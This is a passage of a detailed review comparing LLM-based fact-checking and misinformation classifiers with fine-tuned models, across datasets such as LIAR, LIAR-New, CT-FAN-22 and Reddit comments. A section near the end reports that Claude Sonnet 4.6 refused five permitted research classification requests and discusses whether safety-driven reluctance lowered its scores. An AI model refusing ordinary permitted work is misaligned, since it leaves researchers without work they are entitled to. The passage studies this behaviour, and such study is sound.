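Errors are in bold. The judge gets six verdicts right with a cut-off of 50 and seven with a cut-off of 71, though the model and its scores are the same in both columns. Raising the cut-off corrected the verdicts on E and F but introduced an error on D. Whether changing the cut-off improves accuracy depends on how many statements of each kind score between the old cut-off and the new one.

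Adjusting the threshold helped on LIAR because GPT-4 tended to rate statements as truer than PolitiFact did. Some of these disagreements were slight. One researcher read GPT-4's explanations for 20 wrong verdicts and found 13 of them reasonable. Often GPT-4 had scored the statement near 50 and PolitiFact also considered it mixed, but their ratings fell on opposite sides of the cutoff between true and false.

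Other models can lean the opposite way on other claims. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese fact-checking, found that language models tended to classify items as misinformation. So there is no reason to expect a threshold of 71 to suit another model or source.

A judge with a tuned cut-off is no longer zero-shot, because finding the cut-off took 1,284 labelled statements. Tuning sets only one number and leaves GPT-4's weights unchanged, but that number reflects how strict PolitiFact's editors are and how many of LIAR's statements are true. A zero-shot judge does not have this information about the test. Anyone judging a new source without labels should expect results similar to those for the default cut-off or the yes/no prompt. The exact cut-off matters less than the general range. The best cut-offs on the test set itself, calculated afterwards, were between 62 and 67 and would have added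 at most one point of accuracy.

Tuning the cut-off also cannot make up for scores that don't separate true claims from false ones. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave the same prompt to the open model Llama 2 in *Open, Closed, or Small Language Models for Text Classification?*, a companion paper with some of the same researchers. Its accuracy on LIAR was 50.0% with 13 billion weights and 49.1% with 70 billion. When they used the test labels to pick the best possible cut-off, both versions rose to 56.4%, the same accuracy as calling every claim true.

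### From LIAR to CT-FAN-22

Transfer means training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another, which is closer to the situation of a user whose items come from a new source. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on LIAR and tested it on the English part of CT-FAN-22, which contains 612 news articles with verdicts from about twenty fact-checking websites. The dataset's makers sorted these verdicts into false, partially false, true and other. The researchers grouped the six LIAR grades evenly into three classes and divided GPT-4's scores the same way. Neither model could answer "other", so both got every article with that label wrong.

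| CT-FAN-22, English | Macro-F1, four labels | Macro-F1, without "other" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, score, default cut-offs | 42.8 | 58.6 |
| Best earlier system, trained on CT-FAN-22 | 33.9 | – |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on LIAR | 26.8 | 36.5 |

The left-hand scores look worse than they are, because a judge that never answers "other" gets an F1 of zero for that label, so its average F1 across the four labels cannot exceed 75. Even so, RoBERTa did badly. Its accuracy on the four labels was 47.5%, less than the roughly 51% it would have got by calling every article false.

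Readers can easily misread a companion table on this point. The supplement by Yu and colleagues lists fine-tuned RoBERTa at 64.7 on LIAR and 23.0 on CT-FAN-22, which looks like a collapse on unfamiliar data. But 64.7 is an accuracy with two labels, and 23.0 is a macro-F1 with more than two. Moreover, RoBERTa had trained on each dataset's own training items, so neither figure measures transfer. The transfer score is the 26.8, on a separate row. (The paper's main table gives RoBERTa 61.5 on LIAR, but the supplement has this figure, with the same margin of error, for GPT-4. Somebody probably shifted a column.)

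RoBERTa thus did slightly better on CT-FAN-22 after training on LIAR than after training on CT-FAN-22 itself, but it did not do well either way. This weakens the usual interpretation of the experiment, that the classifier learned a skill on LIAR that failed to transfer. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the variety of websites in CT-FAN-22, since LIAR comes only from PolitiFact. The amount and length of the text could matter just as much. CT-FAN-22 has only 900 training articles, many of them thousands of tokens long, and a standard RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens.

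The comparison with the best earlier system is better evidence for GPT-4. That system scored nine points lower even though it had trained on CT-FAN-22. This training should have given it an unfair advantage, because Thibault and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict many of the dataset's labels from its 40 most frequent words. On the German part, which has no German training data, GPT-4 scored 38.7 with an English prompt, and the best earlier system scored 29.0.

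### Claims from after the training cutoff

GPT-4 may have reproduced some of PolitiFact's verdicts on LIAR statements from its training data instead of assessing the statements. PolitiFact publishes its verdicts on the open web, and all of LIAR's statements are years older than GPT-4's training cutoff of September 2021.

The trained classifiers had a similar advantage. Pelrine and colleagues sampled statements that RoBERTa got right and GPT-4 got wrong, and found near-copies of several in LIAR's training set. For example, the test set has "We've doubled the production of clean energy", and the training set has "We've doubled our use of renewable energy". Across the whole test set, the statements that only RoBERTa got right were closer to their nearest training statement than those that only GPT-4 got right, by a small margin that was unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers tried to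 give GPT-4 the same advantage by adding the nearest training statement and its label to its prompt. One wording of the prompt raised accuracy from 64.9% to 66.6%, and another lowered it to 63.5%.

The statements in LIAR-New date from October 2021 onwards, which largely rules out recall by GPT-4. About 85% of them are false, but a judge that called them all false would have a macro-F1 of only 46. The table shows macro-F1 separately for the statements that the annotators considered possible, hard or impossible to assess as written. RoBERTa was trained on LIAR's six grades.

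| Macro-F1 on LIAR-New | Possible | Hard | Impossible | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, yes/no | 73.7 | 68.8 | 58.5 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4, score, cut-off 50 | 61.5 | 61.1 | 49.9 | 60.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 57.3 | 60.9 | 71.5 | 64.0 |

GPT-4 beat RoBERTa by almost five points with the yes/no prompt but lost to it by 3.5 points with the score prompt.

GPT-4 did best on statements that contained enough information to assess. RoBERTa did best on statements that nobody could assess, and only this put it ahead of GPT-4's score prompt overall. To do better on those statements, RoBERTa must have been using cues other than truth, perhaps phrases that tend to appear in statements PolitiFact rates false. These cues carried over from LIAR to LIAR-New because both come from PolitiFact, but there is little reason to expect them to work on statements from other sources.

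GPT-4 could have earned its score on possible statements without knowing about events after its cutoff, because many new statements concern older facts and an informed guess is often enough for the rest. Newer knowledge does seem to help a little. Vergho, Godbout and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing GPT-4 and Open-Source Language Models in Misinformation Mitigation*, gave the score prompt to a GPT-4 version from November 2023 with more recent training data. Its macro-F1 on LIAR-New was 64.9, against 60.5 for the older version, but its accuracy on LIAR was lower, at 62.4% against 64.9%. The versions differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. LIAR-New is no longer a set of unseen claims for any model with training data from 2023 or later.

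GPT-4 also did worse in French. Two of the researchers translated LIAR-New by hand, and macro-F1 with the yes/no prompt fell from 68.8 to 61.8. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 fills in missing context differently in French, for instance by taking "the president" to mean the French one. If so, performance should have fallen least on the statements that need no such guess. It did with the score prompt, but with the yes/no prompt it fell more on those statements than on the impossible ones, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

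### Letting the model decline

With the third prompt, which allowed an answer of 0.5 in place of a verdict, GPT-4 answered 0.5 for 906 of the LIAR-New statements. It did so for roughly 68% of the impossible statements, 61% of the hard ones and 27% of the possible ones. It was clearly responding to missing context, although it still gave verdicts on about 140 of the impossible statements, which no one could assess. On all the statements where it gave a verdict, its macro-F1 was 76.8, eight points above the yes/no prompt's score on the full set.

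On LIAR, accuracy rose to 82.2%, 14 points above the tuned cut-off, but GPT-4 had declined to judge 914 of the 1,267 statements. It judged about 290 of the remaining 353 correctly, which is less than a quarter of all the statements, compared with about two-thirds under the tuned cut-off. The two accuracies also cover different sets of statements, and the 353 were presumably easier. A fairer test would compare several judges on the same 353, or let each judge decline the same number. Fewer but more accurate verdicts may still be better for a user who would otherwise trust every verdict, because a wrong verdict can do more harm than none.

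The researchers also tried a cruder method, discarding every statement that GPT-4 had scored between 49 and 51. This raised GPT-4's macro-F1 on LIAR-New from 60.5 to 64.3. Doing the same with RoBERTa's probabilities barely changed its macro-F1. A value near the middle was therefore a useful sign of doubt for GPT-4 but not for RoBERTa.

Newer models do not reliably decline when they should. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, offered 15 models the label "not enough information". In tests where software supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, this label counted as correct when the matching summary was missing. The models typically used it for fewer than 10% of claims, and often for the wrong ones. The test was hard because the matching summary was missing for only about 3% of claims, and a model that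 knew the answer without it would have been marked wrong for giving that answer.

### Scores as probabilities

A truth score of 80 sounds like an 80% chance that the statement is true, but nothing guarantees this. Pelrine and colleagues used a standard correction known as Platt's method, which converts a score *s* into a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where *a* and *b* are the two numbers that best fit a set of labelled statements. They used the validation set, so this step, like the tuned cut-off, requires labels. To check the result, they sorted the predictions into ten groups of equal size and compared the average predicted probability in each group with the share of statements that were in fact true. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, was 5.9 percentage points for GPT-4.

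SqueezeBERT, a small trained classifier with an unremarkable accuracy of 63.1%, appeared to have even lower calibration error. However, a judge that gave every LIAR statement a probability of 56% would also have almost no calibration error, and it would be useless for separating true statements from false ones. After the correction, both GPT-4 and SqueezeBERT rarely gave probabilities near 0 or 1, so they seldom identified cases that a user could act on with confidence.

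GPT-4's scores also vary when it rates the same statement repeatedly. It rated each LIAR statement ten times at a temperature of 0, the setting that makes its output least random, and the scores typically varied by only about two points on the 100-point scale. For five statements, however, the highest and lowest scores were more than 50 points apart, and at a temperature of 1 this happened with 40 statements, so two people who ask about the same claim could occasionally get opposite verdicts.

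Adding examples or chain-of-thought instructions to a prompt does not necessarily make a model's confidence more accurate. In *CANDY*, examples raised the measured overconfidence of GPT-4o from 7.2 to 7.9 and that of GPT-4 Turbo from 10.7 to 12.6. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered it for GPT-4o but raised it for GPT-4 Turbo.

### Unstable versions and open models

Vergho and colleagues combined their own runs of GPT-3.5 with runs from earlier papers. The model versions are from March and June 2023. The prompt from Hu and colleagues is the zero-shot prompt from their comparison with BERT, and it nearly paraphrases the yes/no prompt.

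| GPT-3.5 | LIAR, accuracy | LIAR-New, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| March, 0–100 score | 67.3 | 61.1 |
| March, yes/no | 65.5 | 63.2 |
| March, prompt from Hu and colleagues | 57.3 | 54.5 |
| June, 0–100 score | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| June, yes/no | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| June, prompt from Hu and colleagues | 53.7 | 44.1 |

The best and worst results on LIAR are almost 14 points apart, a far larger difference than any between GPT-4 and the good trained classifiers. At its best, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with the same prompt and the default cut-off. At its worst, it did less well than a judge that called everything true. Fine-tuning did not help either: when Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on LIAR, its accuracy with the score prompt was 57.2%. (They label the 61.1 and 55.7 on LIAR-New as accuracy, so the right-hand column may mix two metrics.)

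Vergho and colleagues suggest that this instability could explain why Hu and colleagues found that trained classifiers outperformed GPT models and Pelrine and colleagues did not. It probably explains part of the disagreement, since the zero-shot prompt in the earlier experiment worked poorly for GPT-3.5. But Hu and colleagues also tried better prompts, and BERT still did better. They used a weaker model than GPT-4, and familiarity with a source helps more on their datasets than on LIAR.

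GPT-4 was steadier, but its accuracy on LIAR with the yes/no prompt still fell from 66.5% in the March 2023 version to 56.0% in the June version. When the model had to write an analysis before giving its score, accuracy fell less, from 68.4% to 64.9%. With the March version, this prompt also did better than the plain score prompt on all three English datasets, but it cost $23 instead of $3 to run on the LIAR test set. A commercial model's verdict can therefore change because the provider has updated the model, so a user who wants stable results has to fix the version and test again after any change.

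Open models avoid this problem because users can keep a copy of the weights. Llama 2 was close to chance, but Zephyr, a small chat model built on Mistral, came much nearer to GPT-4. When it wrote an analysis first, Zephyr reached 62.9% on LIAR and a macro-F1 of 63.2 on LIAR-New, where the two GPT-4 versions with a similar prompt scored about 65. Its training data was recent enough to cover the LIAR-New period, which may have helped. On the long articles of CT-FAN-22, it scored 33.0, ten points behind GPT-4 and about level with the best earlier system.

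### Scores since 2025

Scores on PolitiFact claims have risen only a little since then, at least for models without web search. DeVerna and colleagues tested models on 6,137 claims from 2007 to 2024, using all six grades. Without search, macro-F1 ranged from 0.14 for a small Llama model to 0.38 for OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4o scored 0.26, and its accuracy of 27% was lower than the 31% it would have reached by answering "false" every time. Scores varied little with the year of the claim.

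Six grades make the task much harder, since a model that answers "false" where PolitiFact chose "pants on fire" gets no credit. Declining to answer also appears to count as an error, so caution may explain some of the low scores. On LIAR's six grades, the 2023 version of GPT-4 was 28% accurate and the best trained classifier was 30% accurate. OpenAI's o1 did better than either, at 42%, but it judged different claims, and DeVerna and colleagues also told the models who had made each claim.

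The newest two-label result comes from Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. They needed a way to rate millions of posts on X, so they first tested GPT-5.4, without web search, on 2,159 PolitiFact claims from September 2022 to July 2024, leaving out half-true ones. The model scored each claim from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading). With a cut-off of 0.742, its macro-F1 was 0.725. The cheaper GPT-5.4 mini reached 0.698 with a cut-off of 0.86.

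The default cut-off of 0.5 would have worked badly for the mini model, which gave even the claims that PolitiFact rated fully true an average score of 0.656. These scores are high partly because the prompt's definition of misleading includes missing context and unverified assertions. Chuai and colleagues therefore set both cut-offs from the average scores of the mostly false claims. They used the same dataset to set the cut-offs and to measure performance, so the results look somewhat better than they would on new claims.

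GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 90.8% of the false claims and 65.7% of the true ones. Only 201 of the 2,159 claims were true, so these rates imply that its "true" verdicts were wrong more often than right (about 180 wrong and 132 right).

The 0.725 is about four points above GPT-4's score on LIAR-New in 2023, but the conditions were easier. Without half-true claims, fewer cases are borderline, and the claims are old enough that PolitiFact's verdicts may have been in GPT-5.4's training data. Newer models have not improved much on another kind of text either. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested 21 models on Reddit posts about cancer, and GPT-5.5 had a zero-shot weighted F1 of 0.885, no better than the older GPT-4o's 0.888.

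Many PolitiFact statements lack context that even the strongest model would need, so we can't conclude that the models themselves have hardly improved since 2023. Pelrine and colleagues improved GPT-4's performance far more by giving it PolitiFact's own article, with the verdict removed, than by any change of prompt or cut-off.

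## Prompting against fine-tuning in ten datasets and on Reddit

Hu and colleagues compared a large prompted model with a small trained one, so the models differed both in size and in whether they had been trained on labelled examples. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025) prompted and fine-tuned the same models, which separates the effect of training from that of size. Fine-tuning usually worked better, by a margin that varied a lot with the task. Some of the scores for fake news look faulty.

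### The set-up

The three prompted models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen2.5 7B, all small open models from 2024. Maggini and colleagues also fine-tuned these three, along with a version of Llama without instruction training and seven models related to BERT, including RoBERTa and the newer ModernBERT. They left out commercial models because of cost and reproducibility, and their hardware could not run larger open ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about GPT-4 or later models.

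Adjusting all the weights of an eight-billion-weight model takes a great deal of memory, so the researchers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of them. With their settings, a weight matrix W becomes

W + 2BA,

where B has only eight columns and A only eight rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the training program adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

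The study used several kinds of prompt. The general prompt names the task and the labels, and the specific prompt adds a definition by a political scientist. The codebook prompt adds a list of criteria. The list for fake news has ten, such as whether the people and organisations named are real and whether the language is neutral or sensational. A chain-of-thought prompt takes the model through a fixed series of steps, and the few-shot prompts contain one to ten labelled examples.

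The table shows the best fine-tuned model and the best combination of model and prompt on each dataset. The scores are F1 weighted by class size, so poor performance on a rare class lowers them less than it would lower macro-F1.

| Dataset | Labels | Best fine-tuned | Best prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeNewsNet, English | fake, true | 0.945 (Llama) | 0.623 (Mistral) |
| Spanish Fake News Corpus | fake, true | 0.863 (ModernBERT) | 0.679 (Qwen) |
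| Fake.br, Portuguese | fake, true | 0.976 (Llama, Mistral) | 0.364 (Qwen) |
| VIStA-H, English headlines | hyperpartisan, neutral | 0.850 (RoBERTa) | 0.811 (Llama) |
| SemEval-2019, English articles | hyperpartisan, neutral | 0.865 (RoBERTa) | 0.810 (Qwen) |
| Qbias, English | left, centre, right | 0.787 (Mistral) | 0.441 (Llama) |
| CheckThat! 2023, English | left, centre, right | 0.802 (Llama) | 0.476 (Llama) |
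| CheckThat! 2022, English tweets | harmful, not harmful | 0.923 (RoBERTa) | 0.834 (Qwen) |
| CheckThat! 2022, Arabic tweets | harmful, not harmful | 0.883 (XLM-RoBERTa) | 0.851 (Qwen) |
| CheckThat! 2022, Bulgarian tweets | harmful, not harmful | 0.966 (ModernBERT) | 0.864 (Mistral) |

### Fake news

The gap on fake news is between 18 and 61 points, but some of the prompted scores are hard to believe. Half of the Spanish articles are fake, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, yet Mistral with the general prompt scored 14.5%. With accuracy that far below chance, its verdicts must be related to some difference between the fake and the real articles. Reversing them all would give 85.5%, about as good as the best fine-tuned model.

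Qwen's Spanish scores also suggest a fault. With one to nine randomly chosen examples in the prompt, it scored between 0.62 and 0.68. With ten it scored 0.24, and it never scored higher than that when the researchers chose the examples for diversity. Most likely, some runs swapped the two labels. Unreadable answers may also have lowered the scores, since the researchers translated the prompts into Spanish and Portuguese and marked an answer wrong if their software could not interpret it. They blame the small models' limited knowledge of the world, which could explain an accuracy near 50% but not one far below it. The Portuguese articles are also split evenly between real and fake, and accuracy on them never exceeded 44% with any prompt.

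FakeNewsNet gives somewhat better evidence. About 74% of its test items are real, so a judge that called everything real would have a weighted F1 of 0.63. The best prompted result, Mistral with chain-of-thought, was 0.623, so prompting failed by this measure too. But the items average only 16 tokens, little more than a headline, and most of the codebook's criteria are useless on a text that short. The fine-tuned models had trained on 18,556 other items from the same collection, which includes GossipCop, so they could exploit the headline style of outlets like E! Online.

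Something similar may be true of the Portuguese set. A support vector machine, a much older and simpler kind of classifier, had already scored 0.89 on it in 2018. The fake and real articles in the set probably differ in ways that can be detected without any knowledge of the news.

### Bias, hyperpartisanship and harmful tweets

Hyperpartisan news covers real events with an extreme slant, so a judge can often recognise it from the wording. On this task, the best prompts scored four to six points below the best fine-tuned model. The headline test set has only 201 items, so its four-point gap could partly be luck.

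Political bias was much harder for the prompted models. They scored at most 0.48 with three labels, while fine-tuned ones reached about 0.80. (The average of 0.849 that Maggini and colleagues give for fine-tuned Mistral seems to be an error, because its two scores average 0.788.) Explaining the labels did not help much. On Qbias, the codebook even lowered Llama's score from 0.426 to 0.324. Each dataset's boundary between left and centre is largely a convention, and models probably learn it better from thousands of labelled articles than from a paragraph of definitions.

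The scores for detecting harmful tweets about COVID-19 look high mainly because few of the tweets are harmful. Answering "not harmful" every time would score 0.77 in English and Arabic and 0.96 in Bulgarian, where only about ten of the 325 test tweets are harmful. ModernBERT's 0.966 in Bulgarian is barely above that baseline. In English and Arabic, the best prompted and fine-tuned models both beat the baseline, with the fine-tuned models ahead of the prompted ones by nine points in English and three in Arabic.

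Chain-of-thought prompting did badly on these tweets. It lowered Mistral's score in English from 0.720 to 0.252. The researchers suggest that the models struggled to reason in languages with little training data, but that cannot explain the drop in English. The prompt may have caused it, since it told the model to analyse the tweet for fake news but then to answer "harmful" or "neutral".

### Where prompting won

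In a study whose final version was published at the ICWSM conference in 2026, Maggini and colleagues report that fine-tuning a general-purpose model beat prompting it in 28 of 33 cases. They tested three models on ten datasets, which makes only 30 pairs, not 33, but their tables do contain five exceptions.

| Model and dataset | Fine-tuned | Best prompt | Training items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SemEval articles | 0.677 | 0.810 (codebook) | 645 |
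| Mistral, SemEval articles | 0.733 | 0.784 (seven examples) | 645 |
| Qwen, Spanish fake news | 0.675 | 0.679 (five examples) | 676 |
| Llama, VIStA-H headlines | 0.782 | 0.811 (nine examples) | 1,999 |
| Qwen, English tweets | 0.806 | 0.834 (one example) | 3,323 |

The text mentions only the three exceptions that involve Qwen, which makes the exceptions look specific to that model. The size of the training set seems at least as important. All five exceptions occur on datasets with fewer than 3,500 training items, and of the five datasets that small, only the Bulgarian tweets produced none. The margins also slightly favor prompting, because the table reports the best of about twenty prompts, chosen after the results were known.

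Even with few labels, a small trained classifier can outperform prompting. RoBERTa, trained on the same 645 SemEval articles, scored 0.865, higher than any prompt or larger fine-tuned model. ModernBERT also outperformed them all on the Spanish articles, with 676 to train on. When labels are scarce, training a small classifier may be safer than fine-tuning a model many times its size.

### Choosing the examples

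A few-shot prompt has room for only a handful of examples, so the choice of examples could matter. Random selection may pick several that are nearly alike. Maggini and colleagues instead used a determinantal point process, a random sampling method that favours varied sets.

1. A language model converts each training item into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. The program computes a matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair of items.
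3. It draws a set Y of examples with probability P(Y) = det(K_Y) / det(K + I), where K_Y is the part of the matrix that concerns the items in Y, and I is the identity matrix.

The determinant is small when the items resemble one another. For two items, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and *s* to the other, it is 1 − *s*². This is 0.19 for two near-copies (*s* = 0.9) and 0.99 for two unrelated items (*s* = 0.1), so the program is about five times as likely to draw the unrelated pair.

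Diversity helped one model and hurt another, as the scores on the SemEval articles show.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama, random | Llama, diverse | Mistral, random | Mistral, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.664 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.741 | 0.713 |
| 6 | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.682 |
| 8 | 0.590 | 0.692 | 0.770 | 0.702 |
| 10 | 0.587 | 0.696 | 0.771 | 0.687 |

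Qwen scored about the same either way. Diverse examples sometimes made the results more stable. With eight examples, the standard deviation of Llama's score fell from 0.089 to 0.013. On other datasets the spread stayed the same or grew, so the results don't justify the extra effort in general.

More examples did not reliably help either. Llama scored 0.678 on these articles with no examples, 0.751 with one and 0.587 with ten. Prompt length may be part of the reason, since the articles average more than 700 tokens and Llama did improve on the 13-token VIStA-H headlines, from 0.742 with no examples to 0.811 with nine. It can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral kept improving on the long articles up to seven examples. A user would have to test the number of examples for each model and dataset, which again takes labelled data.

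### Nine hundred Reddit comments

In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial models on a different task: classifying how people's comments responded to a claim that PolitiFact had already found to be false or mostly false. A comment could express belief in the claim, correct it ("fact-check") or do neither ("other").

The three claims were that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California, that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach against COVID-19, and that tattoos on Kilmar Ábrego García's knuckles prove that he belongs to the gang MS-13. From about 65,000 Reddit comments on these claims, the researchers selected 300 per claim, 100 for each label. GPT-4o suggested candidates, and a person made the final selection. Two annotators agreed on 83% of the comments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, and most of their disagreements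 involved the label "other".

The trained classifiers were RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The researchers divided the comments into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every comment. The prompted models got no examples and had to choose among "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary".

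| F1 | Belief | Fact-check | Other | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
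| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| BART-MNLI | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

RoBERTa's 12-point lead over Haiku is statistically significant, though its seven-point lead on the tattoo claim alone is not. Haiku and Flash Lite are cheap models from 2025, and Sonnet 4.6 was released in 2026. The researchers queried all three in April 2026, when none was its maker's strongest model.

BART-MNLI is the oldest of the models that got no training on the comments. Unlike the others, it estimates the probability that a text implies a sentence, here "This text is about" followed by a label, and chooses the label with the highest probability. Lee and colleagues call it a surprisingly strong baseline, but guessing among three equally common labels would also give a macro-F1 of about 0.33.

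### Why the models missed belief

Most of RoBERTa's lead comes from comments that express belief, where it beat Haiku by 18 points. Lee and colleagues explain that people who correct a claim tend to cite evidence or contradict it openly, while belief is often implicit, emotional or sarcastic. This explanation is plausible, and RoBERTa also did worse on belief than on corrections. Its score varied a good deal between the five parts, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

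The definition of belief probably matters as much. It covered public outrage and anger at billionaires for the water claim, and ridicule and political humour for the bleach claim. An invented comment such as "People like this belong in prison" would count as belief under the annotators' guidelines if it appeared under the water story. A prompted model saw only the comment and the three labels, without the guidelines or the claim, so "neutral or unrelated commentary" would have been a sensible answer. RoBERTa did not see the claim either, but it could learn from up to 240 labelled comments on each story that angry ones usually counted as belief.

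This also limits what the result means for fact-checking. A model can correctly answer that no couple owns California's water and still misclassify an angry comment about them, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to equate asking a chatbot whether a claim is true with asking it to classify the surrounding discussion.

### What better labels changed

In a second round, the prompted models chose from six labels for each claim, which were more concrete than the original classes. For example, "outrage" and "endorse" replaced the generic "spreads misinformation" for the water claim, and "criminal" replaced it for the tattoo claim. Software then converted the answers back to the original three classes.

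| Macro-F1 | Water | Bleach | Tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, generic labels | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, specific labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, generic labels | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, specific labels | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Sonnet's average rose from 0.42 to 0.57, which moved it from worst to best of the three commercial models and cut RoBERTa's lead from 20 points to five. On the water claim, Sonnet's F1 for belief was 0.72, and its overall score was higher than DistilBERT's 0.60. The paper's main comparison, 0.62 against 0.50, excludes these results, so it overstates how far the best prompted model was behind.

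Specific labels did not help Haiku, which lost eight points on the bleach claim. With these labels, Llama 3 70B's F1 for belief was only 0.09 on the water claim. A more specific label may therefore not improve a given model's answers.

The specific labels also gave the models some information about the test, because Lee and colleagues wrote those labels after reading the annotated comments, including the ones used for scoring. As with GPT-4's tuned cut-off on LIAR, the judge was no longer strictly zero-shot. The comparison is still useful because it suggests that much of what RoBERTa learned in training was what the annotators meant by their labels, and a prompt can convey part of that in a few words.

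### Five refusals

Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to classify five of the 900 comments, citing violations of its usage policy. The researchers sent these five to an older version, Claude Sonnet 4, which labelled them all. No other model refused.

Lee and colleagues link the refusals to Sonnet's F1 of 0.17 on belief. They think safety training makes the model reluctant to say that a comment "spreads misinformation" without strong evidence. The refusals themselves cannot have caused the low score, since there were only five and each comment eventually got a label. The same reluctance could reasonably explain the results on the other comments, and it fits with the improvement under labels that accuse nobody. But those labels also gave the model more detail about what to look for, which would have helped even a model without that reluctance. A prompt that stated the claim and asked whether the commenter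 seemed to accept it would help to separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not try one.

The trained classifier is cheaper at high volume. RoBERTa took about seven thousandths of a second per comment on the researchers' own hardware. They report that the commercial models cost $0.18 to $3.11 per thousand comments. Those prices cover both rounds of labels, so a single pass would be cheaper. Neither figure includes the work of annotating 900 comments, and a new claim might require more annotation.

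### How people do on the same posts

A macro-F1 of 0.62 is easier to judge against human performance, but Lee and colleagues measured only how often their annotators agreed. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, 2026) directly compares how well people and models judge whether posts are true. In the study, 25 students at the University of Bristol each rated 60 posts from MuMiN, a collection of posts on X linked to fact-checkers' verdicts. A rating of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale counted as a verdict of misinformation. Four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 answered the same questions.

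| | Accuracy | F1 for misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 70.1% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.2% | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.9% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 0.68 |

The human score is presumably higher than the full group of 25 students would have achieved. The researchers kept only 18 of them, partly because those 18 had agreed more often with the MuMiN labels, and then scored them against the same labels.

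The test was also tiny. The models' precision and recall are consistent with a set of 61 posts, 44 of them false, although Wojtczak and colleagues put the share of misinformation at 88%. On a set that size, the panel's lead over GPT-4 Turbo amounts to about two posts. The panel may not have led at all, because GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy with chain-of-thought is 67.2% in the abstract but 72.1% in a separate table of prompts, and the higher figure exceeds the panel's accuracy.

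Calling every post misinformation would also have scored 72.1%, with an F1 of 0.84. The panel came close to doing that, since its precision and recall imply that the average member recognised only two or three of the 17 accurate posts, while GPT-4 Turbo recognised five and GPT-3.5 twelve. The experiment therefore mostly shows that students who expect misinformation will label posts as misinformation, and it is weak evidence that people are better than these models at telling true posts from false ones.

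The difference was larger on questions about a post's intent and how readers would perceive it, including whether it was sarcastic. GPT-4 Turbo matched the panel's answer 24% of the time, compared with about 60% for individual panel members. Some of that gap exists because each member's own answers helped determine the panel's. Even so, the students often disagreed about what a post was trying to do, and any classifier trained on their answers would reflect that disagreement.

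## ChatEval: how a panel of language models discusses and votes

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has several copies of one language model read two chatbot answers, discuss them and vote on which is better. This follows a practice researchers often use when human raters disagree, which is to ask several and go with the majority. Researchers who build other multi-agent judges, including some for fake news, now compare them with ChatEval. The paper tested how well the panel judged the quality of answers, not their truth, and discussion brought only small gains. When other researchers ran ChatEval on fake news, the panel did better than a single model in English and worse in Chinese.

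### The procedure

Each member of the panel, called an agent, is an instance of the model with its own name, role description and chat history. In the tests, all the agents in a panel used the same model, either ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) or GPT-4, at a temperature of 0, and differed only in their prompts.

The prompt contains a user's question and two answers to it. It asks the agent to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and to score each answer from 1 to 10. It then states that other referees have the same task, includes the discussion so far and the agent's role, and asks for a short message.

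Chan and colleagues wrote five roles. The Critic checks the writing and questions the other agents' judgments, and the Psychologist and the Scientist bring the perspectives of their professions. The other two fit the task less well. The General Public is "interested in the story and looking for updates on the investigation", and the News Author checks consistency with "the original article", but a question about how to handle stress comes with neither. The researchers modelled the roles on earlier work on judging summaries, which probably explains the mismatch.

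In the default version, called one-by-one, the discussion runs as follows.

1. The program gives each of the N agents a role and an empty history.
2. The first agent writes a message.
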